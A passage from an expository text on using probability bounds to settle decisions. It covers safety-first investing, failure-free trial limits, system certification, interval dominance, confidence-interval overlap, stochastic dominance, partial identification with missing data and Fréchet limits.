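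Chebyshev's inequality uses the standard deviation as well, which measures how far values typically spread around the mean. The probability that a value is at least k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k², whatever the shape of the distribution. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy based a "safety first" rule for investors on this inequality. Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, sets out the argument. An investor picks a disastrous return, r₀, below the mean return, μ. If σ is the standard deviation, a disaster is (μ − r₀)/σ standard deviations below the mean, so:

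probability of a return of r₀ or less ≤ (σ / (μ − r₀))²

Suppose a fund has a mean return of 6% and a standard deviation of 4%, and an investor considers a loss of 10% or more a disaster. A 10% loss is 16 percentage points below the mean, or four standard deviations, so the probability of a disaster is at most 1/16, or 6.25%. An investor who accepts up to a 10% chance of disaster can buy the fund. For an investor who accepts at most 5%, the bound does not settle the decision, and the fund may well be safe enough. If its returns followed a normal distribution, the probability of a disaster would be only about 0.003%.

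Chebyshev's inequality covers unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. A one-sided version, Cantelli's inequality, covers only the low ones and gives a limit of 1/(1 + k²), which is 1/17 here, or about 5.9%. An investor with a ceiling of 6% can therefore accept the fund using the same information that seemed insufficient under Chebyshev's inequality. The mean and standard deviation alone cannot give a smaller limit, because a fund that loses 10% with probability 1/17 and otherwise gains 7% also has a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 4%, and its risk of disaster is exactly 1/17.

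Roy used his bound to rank investments, choosing the one with the highest (μ − r₀)/σ, now called the Sharpe ratio. Pav shows that this ranking can go wrong. In his example, one asset has a mean return of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%, and another is identical except for a one-in-10,000 chance of an extra 25%. The second asset can never do worse, but the possible bonus raises its standard deviation enough to lower its ratio from 0.1 to 0.0995. An upper limit that is higher than necessary is a smaller problem in a threshold test. It can leave the decision unsettled, but it can't make an investor accept too much risk if the mean and standard deviation are right.

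Roy wrote that a man who wants advice "will not be grateful for the suggestion that he maximise expected utility", which is the main alternative to Roy's rule. But a ceiling on the probability of disaster doesn't account for the disaster's size. The investor with the 10% cut-off would treat a loss of 11% and a loss of 90% as the same event.

### Bounds from trials without a failure

A record with no failures also gives an upper limit. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general formula, where 1 − α is the confidence level:

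upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0998%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials and gives 0.1%. A product with this record passes if the ceiling on its failure rate is 0.5%. If the ceiling is 0.05%, the result is undecided, because a product with a true failure rate of 0.08% would still have about a 9% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. It takes about 6,000 failure-free trials to pass at 0.05%, but only about 600 at 0.5%. A failure-free record can never lead to rejection, because it is compatible with a failure rate of zero.

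Carter and Woolson apply the formula to cisplatin, a cancer drug that can permanently damage the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a treatment meant to protect their hearing and none loses any, the upper limit on the rate of hearing loss is 28% at 90% confidence, so the treatment passes a preliminary test against the 31% rate. At 95% confidence the limit is 35%, so the test is undecided. Carter and Woolson argue that a less strict confidence level can make sense in a pilot study, because passing only leads to another trial.

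The formula holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consisted of 100 runs on each of 30 machines, and any machine with a certain hidden defect failed on every run. Repeat runs on the same machine would add no information about the defect. The effective number of trials would be 30, and the 95% upper limit on the share of defective machines would be 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

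The testers must also have been able to notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a drug trial, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If a side effect takes a year to appear, a six-week trial can't put a useful limit on how likely it is, however many patients take part.

Reading an upper limit as an estimate is also a mistake. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug companies using the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that patients report only after a drug goes on sale. This can make a side effect seem more common than it is. If none of 300 trial patients had a side effect, the upper limit is 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million.

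### Optimal bounds for certifying a system

Engineers face the three-way test when they must show that an aircraft or a dam is safe enough. Owhadi and colleagues list some ceilings used in practice. The highest acceptable probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic event in aviation, and 0.05 for the collapse of a soil embankment in a surface mine. US environmental legislation uses a ceiling of 10⁻⁶ on the extra lifetime risk of cancer from a substance, although according to one critique they cite, there is no sound scientific or economic basis for applying that figure to hazardous waste clean-up.

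Their method, optimal uncertainty quantification, starts from everything the engineers know about a system from physical laws, experiments and expert judgement. The engineers then consider every scenario consistent with that information. A scenario combines a description of how the system responds to its inputs with a probability distribution for those inputs. This goes further than a credal set of distributions, because the system's behaviour can be uncertain as well. If L and U are the lowest and highest failure probabilities across all the scenarios, and ε is the ceiling, the engineers should:

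- certify the system if U ≤ ε, because it is safe even in the worst case
- reject it if L > ε, because it is unsafe even in the best case
- otherwise report that the information is insufficient

The limits L and U are optimal because nobody could tighten them without more information. For any number below U, at least one scenario that fits the information has a higher probability of failure. When the ceiling lies between L and U, some scenarios that fit the information are safe and others are unsafe, so no analysis of that information could justify either answer.

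Owhadi and colleagues demonstrate the method on a steel ball, 1.8 mm across, fired at a steel plate. The plate's thickness, the ball's speed and the angle of impact vary independently within known ranges. The average area of the hole is between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres. The system fails if the ball makes no hole.

| Information about how the hole depends on the inputs | Method | Upper limit on failure |
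|---|---|---|
| How much each input can change the size of the hole | McDiarmid's inequality, a standard formula | 66.4% |
| How much each input can change the size of the hole | Optimal bound | 43.7% |
| A formula for the size of the hole | Optimal bound, found by computer search | 37.9% |

If the ceiling were 50%, McDiarmid's inequality would not be enough to determine whether the system meets it, but the optimal bound would be enough to certify the system from the same information. If the ceiling were 40%, certifying the system would require the formula for the size of the hole.

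Searching every possible distribution would be impossible, but Owhadi and colleagues prove that in this problem the search needs only distributions that give each input at most two values. This extends the idea of checking the ends of an interval. In the worst case their computer found, 62.1% of plates have the minimum thickness and 37.9% have the maximum, and the ball travels just too slowly to pierce the thick ones. The ball strikes head-on, so ruling out the steepest angles would not lower the limit, but more precise information about plate thickness might.

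They distinguish the proof from the 37.9% figure, which a search algorithm produced. If the search missed the true worst case, the upper limit would be too low, and an engineer relying on it might certify an unsafe system. The guarantee also requires the real system to be among the scenarios considered. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) uses the same three results and illustrates how the two limits converge as engineers add information.

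### Certified decisions

Limits based on sample data can be wrong, so a decision-maker needs to know how much loss could result from relying on them. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, calculate this for someone choosing between an analyst's recommendation and a safe default. Losses range from 0 to 1, and the default has a known loss, C. The analyst uses data to recommend an action and supplies a certificate, R, an upper limit on that action's loss. The limit must hold with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the true state of the world.

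The decision-maker adopts the recommendation only when R is at most C, and otherwise keeps the default. The expected loss then satisfies:

expected loss ≤ C + α(1 − C)

The proof has two cases. If the certificate is correct, any action the decision-maker adopts has a loss of at most R, and therefore at most C. If it is wrong, the loss can be as high as 1, which exceeds the default's loss by 1 − C. The certificate is wrong with probability at most α, so wrong certificates add at most α(1 − C) to the expected loss. With C = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.335. At 99% confidence, it is at most 0.307.

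For example, a city might consider advising low-income families which neighbourhoods to move to. It measures success by the average income rank the children reach as adults, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss is 1 minus this rank. Suppose the rank is 0.45 without advice, and running the programme costs the equivalent of 0.02. The programme must then raise the rank to at least 0.47, so C is 0.53. If the analyst's lower limit on the rank for the recommended neighbourhoods is 0.48, R is 0.52 and the city should adopt the programme, but if the limit is 0.46, R is 0.54 and the city should keep the default. The limit must account for the analyst having picked the neighbourhoods with the best estimates, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

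The result holds even if the analyst is unskilled or doesn't share the decision-maker's aims, as long as the certificates are valid, the loss has a known maximum and the default's loss is known. The guarantee is an average over all the samples the analyst might have drawn, including those that lead the decision-maker to keep the default, so it doesn't imply that 95% of adopted recommendations are good. A poor recommendation might receive a favourable certificate in only 5% of samples, and then every adoption of it would be a mistake. The average loss would still be within the limit because the decision-maker would keep the default in the other 95%.

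Andrews and Chen also show when this threshold rule is the best one available. The decision-maker minimises expected loss according to their own beliefs, but the worst-case expected loss must not exceed C + α(1 − C). The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The decision-maker expects an action with certificate R to have a loss of at most R.
- Any relationship between losses and certificates that is consistent with the guarantee is possible.
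- The choice depends only on R, and not on which action the analyst recommends.
- The decision-maker doesn't choose at random, and commits to adopting the recommendation for at least some value of R.

Under these conditions, the optimal rule is to adopt exactly when R is at most C. Without the commitment to adopt sometimes, the best rule depends on the details of the decision-maker's beliefs.

Analysts can calculate a certificate from a confidence set, a set of values that contains the truth with a stated probability. They find each action's greatest loss across the set and recommend the action whose greatest loss is smallest. That loss is the certificate. Andrews and Chen prove that decision-makers lose essentially nothing by considering only certificates of this kind, because for any other valid certificate, there is one of this kind that matches or improves on it.

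If losses have no maximum, a single wrong certificate could be ruinous, and the limit of C + α(1 − C) no longer applies. Andrews and Chen instead require a certificate for which the ratio of the actual loss to R is at most 1 on average. Adopting only when R is at most C then keeps the expected loss to at most 2C. If the default costs $1,000, the expected loss is at most $2,000.

### When many actions pass

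Actions that each pass a threshold test can together carry a large risk. Suppose an organisation takes 100 actions, each with at most a 0.1% risk of causing an accident. The probability of at least one accident is at most the sum of the individual risks, which is 10%. Without further information, this upper bound can't be reduced, because the accidents might be mutually exclusive, in which case their probabilities add up exactly. If the risks are independent, the bound falls only to about 9.5%. If a single underlying fault would cause all the accidents at once, it falls to 0.1%.

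An organisation that wants to keep the total below 1% can divide that 1% among the actions and limit each to 0.01%. Even at aviation's very low ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year has up to a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year.

Confidence levels also need adjusting when many products are tested. If 100 products each pass on the basis of a 95% upper limit, there is no useful guarantee that all 100 limits are correct. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the testers can require 99.95% confidence for each one. Showing that a product's failure rate is below 0.1% then takes about 7,600 failure-free trials instead of 3,000.

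If 100 treatments each have a positive expected benefit and their effects simply add up, their total expected benefit is also positive. The risk in approving many options separately comes from harms that don't simply add up. For example, a company might survive any one of several losses but go bankrupt if two happen in the same year, and testing each investment separately won't reveal this.

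## How bounds settle a ranking

A ranking, unlike most threshold tests, usually compares two uncertain quantities, often uncertain for the same reason. Suppose alternative A yields 10 in state H and 2 in state T, while B yields 12 in H and −1 in T. The decision-maker knows only that p, the probability of H, is between 0.2 and 0.5.

| | Formula | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of A | 2 + 8p | 3.6 | 6 |
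| Expected utility of B | 13p − 1 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| A's lead over B | 3 − 5p | 2 | 0.5 |

The ranges overlap, because A could be worth as little as 3.6 and B as much as 5.5. But A is worth 3.6 only when p is 0.2, and B is then worth 1.6. A is worth between 0.5 and 2 more than B at every value of p in the range, so the bounds are enough to choose A.

### Interval dominance and maximality

Write lower(A) and upper(A) for the lower and upper expectations of A, and A − B for the difference between the two payoffs in each state. A interval-dominates B when:

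lower(A) > upper(B)

A beats B on the difference test when:

lower(A − B) > 0

A passes the difference test against B if A has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set. Interval dominance is stricter because it requires A's lowest expected utility across the set to exceed B's highest, even if no single distribution produces both.

The maximality criterion keeps every maximal alternative, meaning one that no rival beats on the difference test. Troffaes first removes any alternative if some rival does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This step matters when a state might have zero probability. If A pays 1 more than B in H and the same in T, and p could be 0, then A's smallest possible lead is 0, so the difference test keeps B even though nobody has a reason to choose it.

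The term "interval dominant" can mislead. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, use it for every alternative that survives the interval test, whether or not that alternative dominates another.

If A interval-dominates B, it also beats B on the difference test. The proof takes two lines, with E for the expected utility under a distribution in the credal set:

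E(A) − E(B) ≥ lower(A) − upper(B) for every distribution in the set

so lower(A − B) ≥ lower(A) − upper(B) > 0

The first line holds because A's expected utility is never below its lower expectation and B's is never above its upper expectation. The converse is false. In the example, lower(A) − upper(B) is 3.6 − 5.5 = −1.9, but lower(A − B) is 0.5.

Maximality therefore eliminates every alternative that interval dominance does, and sometimes more. Of Troffaes's six bets on a coin, interval dominance eliminates one and maximality eliminates two. One of the four bets that remain under maximality is still never the best choice.

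### Why the difference decides more cases

An uncertain factor that affects two alternatives equally widens both ranges but does not change the difference between them. Suppose a town is choosing between two sites for a market. Site A is worth 60 and site B is worth 50, and either would gain another 100 if a planned railway opened. If the probability of the railway opening is completely unknown, site A is worth between 60 and 160 and site B between 50 and 150. These ranges overlap almost completely, but A is better by 10 whether or not the railway opens.

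The two tests agree when the distribution that is worst for A is also best for B. For example, suppose A pays 6 in T and nothing in H, B pays 4 in H and nothing in T, and p is again between 0.2 and 0.5. A is worth between 3 and 4.8, and B between 0.8 and 2. A's worst case and B's best case both occur at p = 0.5, so the gap of 1 between the ranges is also A's smallest possible lead. The tests also agree when one alternative has the same value in every state, as walking did in the traveller's choice between walking and the bus.

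With two states, the difference test is the same as the threshold test from the earlier sections. In the opening example, A leads whenever p is below 0.6, so the upper bound of 0.5 is enough to rank A first. Removing the lower bound of 0.2 would widen A's range to 2 through 6 and B's to −1 through 5.5, but A would still lead by at least 0.5 at every p up to 0.5.

The difference test requires the payoff of each alternative in each state. An analyst who receives only the ranges 3.6 to 6 and 1.6 to 5.5 can't apply it, because the ranges don't show that both alternatives depend on p.

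### The cost of the calculations

When there are many states, each bound usually requires solving a linear programme. Troffaes counts 2n bound calculations for interval dominance among n alternatives, since each alternative needs a lower and an upper expectation. Maximality needs n² − n, because the analyst has to check whether each alternative beats each of the others.

Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance*, need only 2n − 1 calculations to apply interval dominance to n alternatives. The analyst finds the highest lower expectation and drops every alternative whose upper expectation is below it. The alternative with the highest lower expectation always survives, so its upper expectation isn't needed.

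For maximality, the 2019 paper reduces the number of comparisons by sorting. The analyst picks any distribution from the credal set and orders the alternatives by their expected utility under it. An alternative can't beat a higher one under every distribution, because it doesn't under this one, so half of the checks are unnecessary. The analyst can also stop considering an alternative as soon as a rival beats it. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so C is still ruled out after B is dropped.

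| Alternatives | Interval dominance, 2n | Maximality, n² − n | Maximality after sorting, at most | Maximality after sorting, if only one survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 200 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 99 |

With two alternatives, the difference test can settle rankings that interval dominance leaves open, and it requires less computation. With 100 alternatives, it can require about 50 times as much computation as interval dominance, or about half as much if the alternatives are sorted and one of them beats all the others.

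Each check can also end early, because only the sign of lower(A − B) matters. Nakharutai and colleagues solve the linear programmes with a method that produces lower and upper limits on the answer, which move closer together as the calculation continues. If the limits are 0.3 and 0.9, the answer must be positive, so the computer can move on to the next pair without finding the exact value.

Troffaes suggested using interval dominance as a first filter because it takes little computation and never removes a maximal alternative. Nakharutai and colleagues tried this on randomly generated problems with 16, 64 or 256 alternatives. The filter sped up an older algorithm by Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer, which solves one large linear programme for each alternative, but it didn't speed up the other two algorithms they tested. Their own sorting algorithm was the fastest in every scenario, and it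 did best without the filter. Judging by the last column of the table, one reason is probably that when most alternatives are easy to eliminate, sorting eliminates them with fewer calculations than the filter needs.

Interval dominance has a practical advantage that these timings don't measure. Different people can calculate the bounds for different alternatives without knowing the other alternatives, as long as they all use the same credal set. Adding a new alternative to 50 others takes two more calculations with interval dominance, but may take 100 with the difference test. For decisions with several stages, however, Troffaes prefers maximality. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last stage, saves a great deal of work in these decisions but can't be used with interval dominance.

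### Overlapping confidence intervals

Statisticians meet the same problem when they compare two estimates. Suppose two treatments have estimated benefits of 10 and 13. The estimates are independent, and each has a standard error of 1, meaning that it typically falls about 1 from the true value. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the intervals are about 8 to 12 and 11 to 15. Because they overlap, a reader might conclude that the data don't show which treatment is better.

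The interval for the difference gives another answer. For independent estimates:

standard error of the difference = √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

The estimated difference is 3, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 5.8. The interval excludes zero, so the data show at the usual 5% level that the second treatment is better.

Because data analysts often use the overlap method, Schenker and Gentleman (2001) compared it with the standard test in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, which is about household surveys of maternal and child health, explains that if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but if they do overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists "overlapping intervals mean no significant difference"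 among common misreadings of confidence intervals.

The overlap method is too strict because it adds the two margins of error. With equal standard errors, a difference has to exceed about 2.8 standard errors to be significant, according to the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/cis*. Two 95% intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 2 × 1.96, or about 3.9, standard errors. The difference of 3 in the example falls between these figures.

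People who want to judge significance from a chart can use narrower intervals. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, overlap between 84% intervals came closest to matching a test at the 5% level. The formula gives about 83% when the standard errors are equal and about 93% when one is ten times the other, so no single level works for every chart.

The difference does better here for a different reason than in the opening example, where A and B depended on the same unknown probability. Here the two errors are unrelated, so it is unlikely that one estimate is far too low while the other is far too high. If 8 to 12 and 11 to 15 were logical limits on two unrelated quantities, the first could be 12 while the second was 11. The difference could then be anywhere from −1 to 7, which would leave the decision open.

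The errors in the two estimates can also be correlated. If researchers try both treatments on the same patients, a patient who responds well to one may tend to respond well to the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference falls to 1 and the interval narrows to between 1 and 5. With a correlation of −0.5, the interval widens to between −0.4 and 6.4, which includes zero. Intervals that don't overlap settle the ranking whatever the correlation, because the standard error of a difference cannot exceed the sum of the two standard errors.

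### Ranking from the order of the states

Sometimes a decision-maker can't put numerical bounds on any probability but can say which states are more likely than others. Such an order, one of the kinds of information Fishburn considered, can still settle a choice. Suppose a caterer is choosing between two menus for an outdoor event and believes that fine weather is at least as likely as cloud, and cloud at least as likely as rain.

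| | Fine | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from menu A | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Profit from menu B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Difference, A − B | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Running total of the differences | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The test is to list the states from most to least likely and add up the differences one at a time. A is at least as good as B under every distribution that fits the order if and only if none of these partial sums is negative. Here the sums are 3, 1 and 1, so the caterer should choose menu A.

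To see why this works, call the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the differences d₁, d₂ and d₃, and the partial sums D₁, D₂ and D₃. A's expected lead can then be written in two ways:

p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ = (p₁ − p₂)D₁ + (p₂ − p₃)D₂ + p₃D₃

Each multiplier on the right is zero or more, because the probabilities are in descending order. If no partial sum is negative, A's expected lead can't be negative. If a partial sum such as D₂ is negative, A's expected lead could be negative too. It would be D₂/2 if fine weather and cloud each had a probability of 1/2, which the caterer can't rule out.

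The same result follows from looking at the corners of the credal set. Three distributions are the most extreme ones that fit the caterer's order:

- fine weather is certain, and A leads by 3
- fine weather and cloud each have a probability of 1/2, and A leads by 0.5
- all three states have a probability of 1/3, and A leads by about 0.33

Every other distribution that fits is a weighted average of these three. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 20% of the first corner, 20% of the second and 60% of the third. A's lead under them is the same weighted average of its leads at the corners: 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.9. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so A leads by at least 0.33 under every distribution that fits.

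Interval dominance would not have settled this decision, because the menus' ranges of value overlap. Across the three corners, menu A is worth between 4.3 and 9 and menu B between 4 and 6.

A small change to the payoffs can leave the decision open. If menu A lost 2 in the rain instead of breaking even, the differences would be 3, −2 and −2, and the partial sums would be 3, 1 and −1. A would then be worse if all three kinds of weather were equally likely, so the ranking alone would not settle the choice. If fine weather has probability p₁, A's lead is 3p₁ − 2(1 − p₁), or 5p₁ − 2, so the caterer could still choose A if confident that p₁ is above 0.4.

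The corner argument also applies to other kinds of information. In *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, Utkin and Augustin (2005) treat the judgment that one state is no more likely than another as one of several statements that put linear limits on the probabilities. In their example, the states are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and an expert judges that the mean is at most 2 and that the probability of 3 is at most 0.3. One action yields 6, 3 and 1 in the three states, and the other yields 2, 7 and 4.

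| Corner of the credal set | First action | Second action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 | −1.3 |

The signs differ, so the expert's two judgements don't settle the choice. An analyst could have stopped after the second corner.

Listing the corners isn't always practical. Utkin and Augustin note that a credal set over m states can have as many as m! corners, which is 3,628,800 for ten states, and they develop a method that doesn't need the list. A complete ordering of ten states produces only ten corners, so the caterer's test would still be easy to do by hand.

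### When the utilities are unknown

We can also settle a ranking when we know the probabilities but not the utilities. Suppose two lotteries offer the same three prizes, and we know only that the buyer prefers more money to less.

| | Nothing | $100 | $500 | Chance of at least $100 | Chance of at least $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lottery B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

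A gives a better chance than B of paying at least $100 and of paying at least $500. Economists say that A has first-order stochastic dominance over B, which means that for every amount x, A is at least as likely as B to pay x or more, and for some x it is more likely. Anyone who prefers more money to less and ranks lotteries by expected utility should then choose A.

The arithmetic is the caterer's with the roles exchanged. If u is the buyer's unknown utility function, A's lead in expected utility is:

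0.1 × [u($100) − u($0)] + 0.2 × [u($500) − u($100)]

The multipliers, 0.1 and 0.2, are A's advantages in the last two columns of the table. The brackets are positive for anyone who prefers more money, so the total is positive too. The caterer knew the payoffs and the order of the probabilities, while here we know the probabilities and need only the order of the payoffs.

Many pairs can't be ranked this way. Fried (2019) gives an example in *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*. One lottery has a 1/3 chance of each of three prizes, and the other has a 1/2 chance of the lowest and a 1/2 chance of the highest. The first is more likely to give at least the middle prize, but the second is more likely to give the top one. Someone who values the middle prize almost as much as the top prize should choose the first lottery, and someone who cares only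 about the top prize should choose the second.

Fried also calculates how often such a comparison succeeds. If two distributions over m possible outcomes are drawn at random, with all distributions equally likely, one dominates the other with probability 2/m. This probability is 1 for two outcomes, 2/3 for three and 1/5 for ten. Real alternatives are rarely random draws, so these figures are only a rough guide. A safer car or a better teacher may improve the chances at every level, which would make dominance much more common than the formula implies.

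We can rank more pairs if we know a little more about the utilities. Suppose Fried's three prizes are $0, $100 and $200. Both lotteries then have an average prize of $100, but the second is more spread out. A person is risk-averse if each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before, and anyone like this should prefer the first lottery. Economists call this relation second-order stochastic dominance.

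Bounds can also replace the known probabilities. If, for every amount x, A's lowest possible chance of paying at least x is no smaller than B's highest possible chance, then A is at least as good as B for everyone who prefers more money. This condition is demanding because the two ranges must be separate at every amount. A test that checks only the sign of the difference between the two chances at each amount is easier to pass, for the same reason as before.

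### The best alternative and the complete order

Choosing one alternative requires much less information than ranking them all. In Pittarelli's example, mentioned earlier, a player has to guess the colour and shape of an object drawn at random from a container of black and white objects, knowing that 70% are black and 60% are spheres. Pittarelli then adds that every object is either aluminium or plywood, that all the plywood ones are spheres, and that 10% of all the objects are white and made of plywood. At least 10% of the objects must therefore be white spheres.

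| Guess | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Expected utility at first | Expected utility with the new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sphere | 10 | 5 | −0.5 to 4 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| Black cylinder | 10 | 1 | 0.1 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| White sphere | 540 | 50 | −50 to 127 | 9 to 127 |
| White cylinder | 10 | 1 | −1 to 2.3 | −1 to 1.2 |

Given the new facts, the player should guess "white sphere", because its lowest possible expected utility, 9, is above the highest for any other guess. The range for "white sphere" is still 118 wide, but it doesn't need to be narrower to settle the choice. Even a lower limit of 9.1% on the share of white spheres would have been enough.

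Second place is still undecided, but this matters only to a player who has more than one guess. White spheres could make up anywhere from 10% to 30% of the objects. The next-best guess is "black sphere" if their share is below 15% and "black cylinder" if it is above 15%.

To establish that one alternative is best, the decision-maker has to settle only the pairs that include it. To choose the top few, they have to establish that each chosen alternative beats each rejected one, but the order within either group doesn't matter. To rank all the alternatives, they have to settle every pair.

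| Task | Pairs to settle | With 10 alternatives | With 100 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best | n − 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Find the top three, in no order | 3(n − 3) | 21 | 291 |
| Order them all | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 |

The analyst can quickly check for a best alternative by picking any distribution in the credal set, finding the alternative with the highest expected utility under it, and comparing that alternative with each of the others using the difference test. If it wins every comparison, it is best under every distribution in the set, which Utkin and Augustin call uniformly optimal. If it loses one, no other alternative can be strictly best under every distribution, because none was strictly best under the one the analyst picked.

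Checking a complete order takes no more calculations than this. The analyst sorts the alternatives under one distribution and tests each against the next one down. The remaining pairs need no test, because an alternative that beats its neighbour also beats everything the neighbour beats. However, a complete order needs tighter bounds, because neighbours tend to be close together.

Suppose 20 job applicants have expected scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100, and an employer knows only bounds that extend equally far above and below each score. To rank all the applicants by interval dominance, the employer needs every applicant's bounds to extend less than 2.5 points in each direction. To hire the best one, the employer needs bounds that tight only for the top two. The bounds for the applicant who scores 50 could extend 47 points in each direction without affecting the choice.

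Finding the best alternative also requires only one bound for each alternative. The employer needs a lower bound for the leading applicant and an upper bound for each of the others. Ranking all the applicants requires both bounds for everyone except the first and the last.

An employer whose first choice might decline the job needs to know the top two applicants in order, but not how the rest rank. With 20 applicants, this requires settling the order of 19 of the 190 pairs for first place and 18 more for second.

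## Where bounds come from and how they go wrong

A decision that bounds settle is only as safe as the bounds themselves, and some bounds rest on assumptions about things nobody has observed.

### Missing data

Suppose a trial randomly assigns patients to a new or an old treatment, and some drop out before anyone records their results. The new treatment works for 70% of the 80% who stay, so it works for at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of all its patients. The old one works for 50% of the 90% who stay, so it works for at least 45% of all its patients.

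| | Success rate if it failed every dropout | Success rate if it cured every dropout |
|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Old treatment | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The new treatment is better even if it cured none of its dropouts and the old treatment cured all of its dropouts, so the comparison requires no assumptions about why patients left.

If s is the success rate among the patients who stay and m is the share missing, the limits are:

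lower limit = (1 − m) · s

upper limit = (1 − m) · s + m

Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the distance between the lower and upper limits on the success rate is m, the share of missing patients. Molinari (2020) proves in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that the data alone can't support narrower limits. The success rate would equal the lower limit if every missing patient had failed, which the data can't rule out.

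A larger trial would reduce sampling error, but it wouldn't narrow these limits if the same share of patients dropped out. The new treatment's lower limit is just 0.01 above the old one's upper limit, and both are estimated from samples. Each group would need about 19,000 patients before a 95% confidence interval for that gap excluded zero.

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a range but would not determine its exact value even in an unlimited sample. In the 1950s, the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case limits for surveys with missing answers but rejected them as too conservative. Manski began the formal analysis of such limits in 1989.

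Much more is missing when patients choose their own treatments, because nobody sees how those who took one treatment would have done on the other. Suppose 60% of patients take treatment A and all recover, while 40% take treatment B and none do. If everyone had taken A, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 0.6 to 1. If everyone had taken B, it could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.6, since the patients who took A might also have recovered on B. These ranges touch at 0.6, and any less extreme results would make them overlap. Without a further assumption, such data can therefore never show that one of two treatments is better. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that, in general, the worst-case limits on a treatment's average effect are as far apart as the best and worst possible outcomes.

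### What assumptions add

Researchers often assume that data are missing at random, which means that whether a result is missing has nothing to do with what it was. The success rates in the trial would then be exactly 0.7 and 0.5. The assumption doesn't change the choice there, but it can in other cases. If the new treatment had succeeded in 60% of the 70% of patients who stayed, its success rate would lie between 0.42 and 0.72, which overlaps the old treatment's range of 0.45 to 0.55. The assumption would favour the new treatment, by 0.6 to 0.5. But if the patients who left did so because the new treatment wasn't working, its true rate would be 0.42, below the old treatment's minimum of 0.45.

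Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. He recommends starting with no assumptions about the missing data and adding them one at a time, so readers can see how much each one contributes.

One of his examples concerns the survival of patients treated by three clinicians. Missing data leave the survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first clinician, 0.2 and 0.6 for the second, and 0.5 and 1 for the third. If all three groups have the same survival rate, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower limit comes from the third clinician's range and the upper limit from the second's, even though the first clinician's range is the narrowest.

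Combining ranges like this can settle a threshold test only if one of them would settle it alone. With a threshold of 0.45, for example, the third clinician's patients pass on their own data, and the assumption of a common rate extends that result to the other two groups. That assumption would have to be false if the ranges had no value in common, but an overlap doesn't show that it is true.

Even a mild assumption can be enough for a decision. In an example in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024), the last step is to assume that at most 80% of the missingness in either treatment group is related to the outcome. This narrows the treatment's average effect to between about 0.03 and 0.29. The range is still wide, but it lies entirely above zero, which settles the direction of the effect.

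### Unknown dependence

A planner may know how likely each of two events is without knowing how likely they are to happen together. Suppose a concert needs both its equipment and its crew to arrive on time, and the equipment is late 10% of the time and the crew 20%. If the two are never late together, at least one is late 30% of the time. If the crew is late whenever the equipment is, at least one is late only 20% of the time. The probability that both arrive on time is therefore between 70% and 80%.

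These are the Fréchet limits, which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet formalised from an idea that the logician George Boole had suggested a century earlier. If a and b are the probabilities of two events, then:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(a, b)

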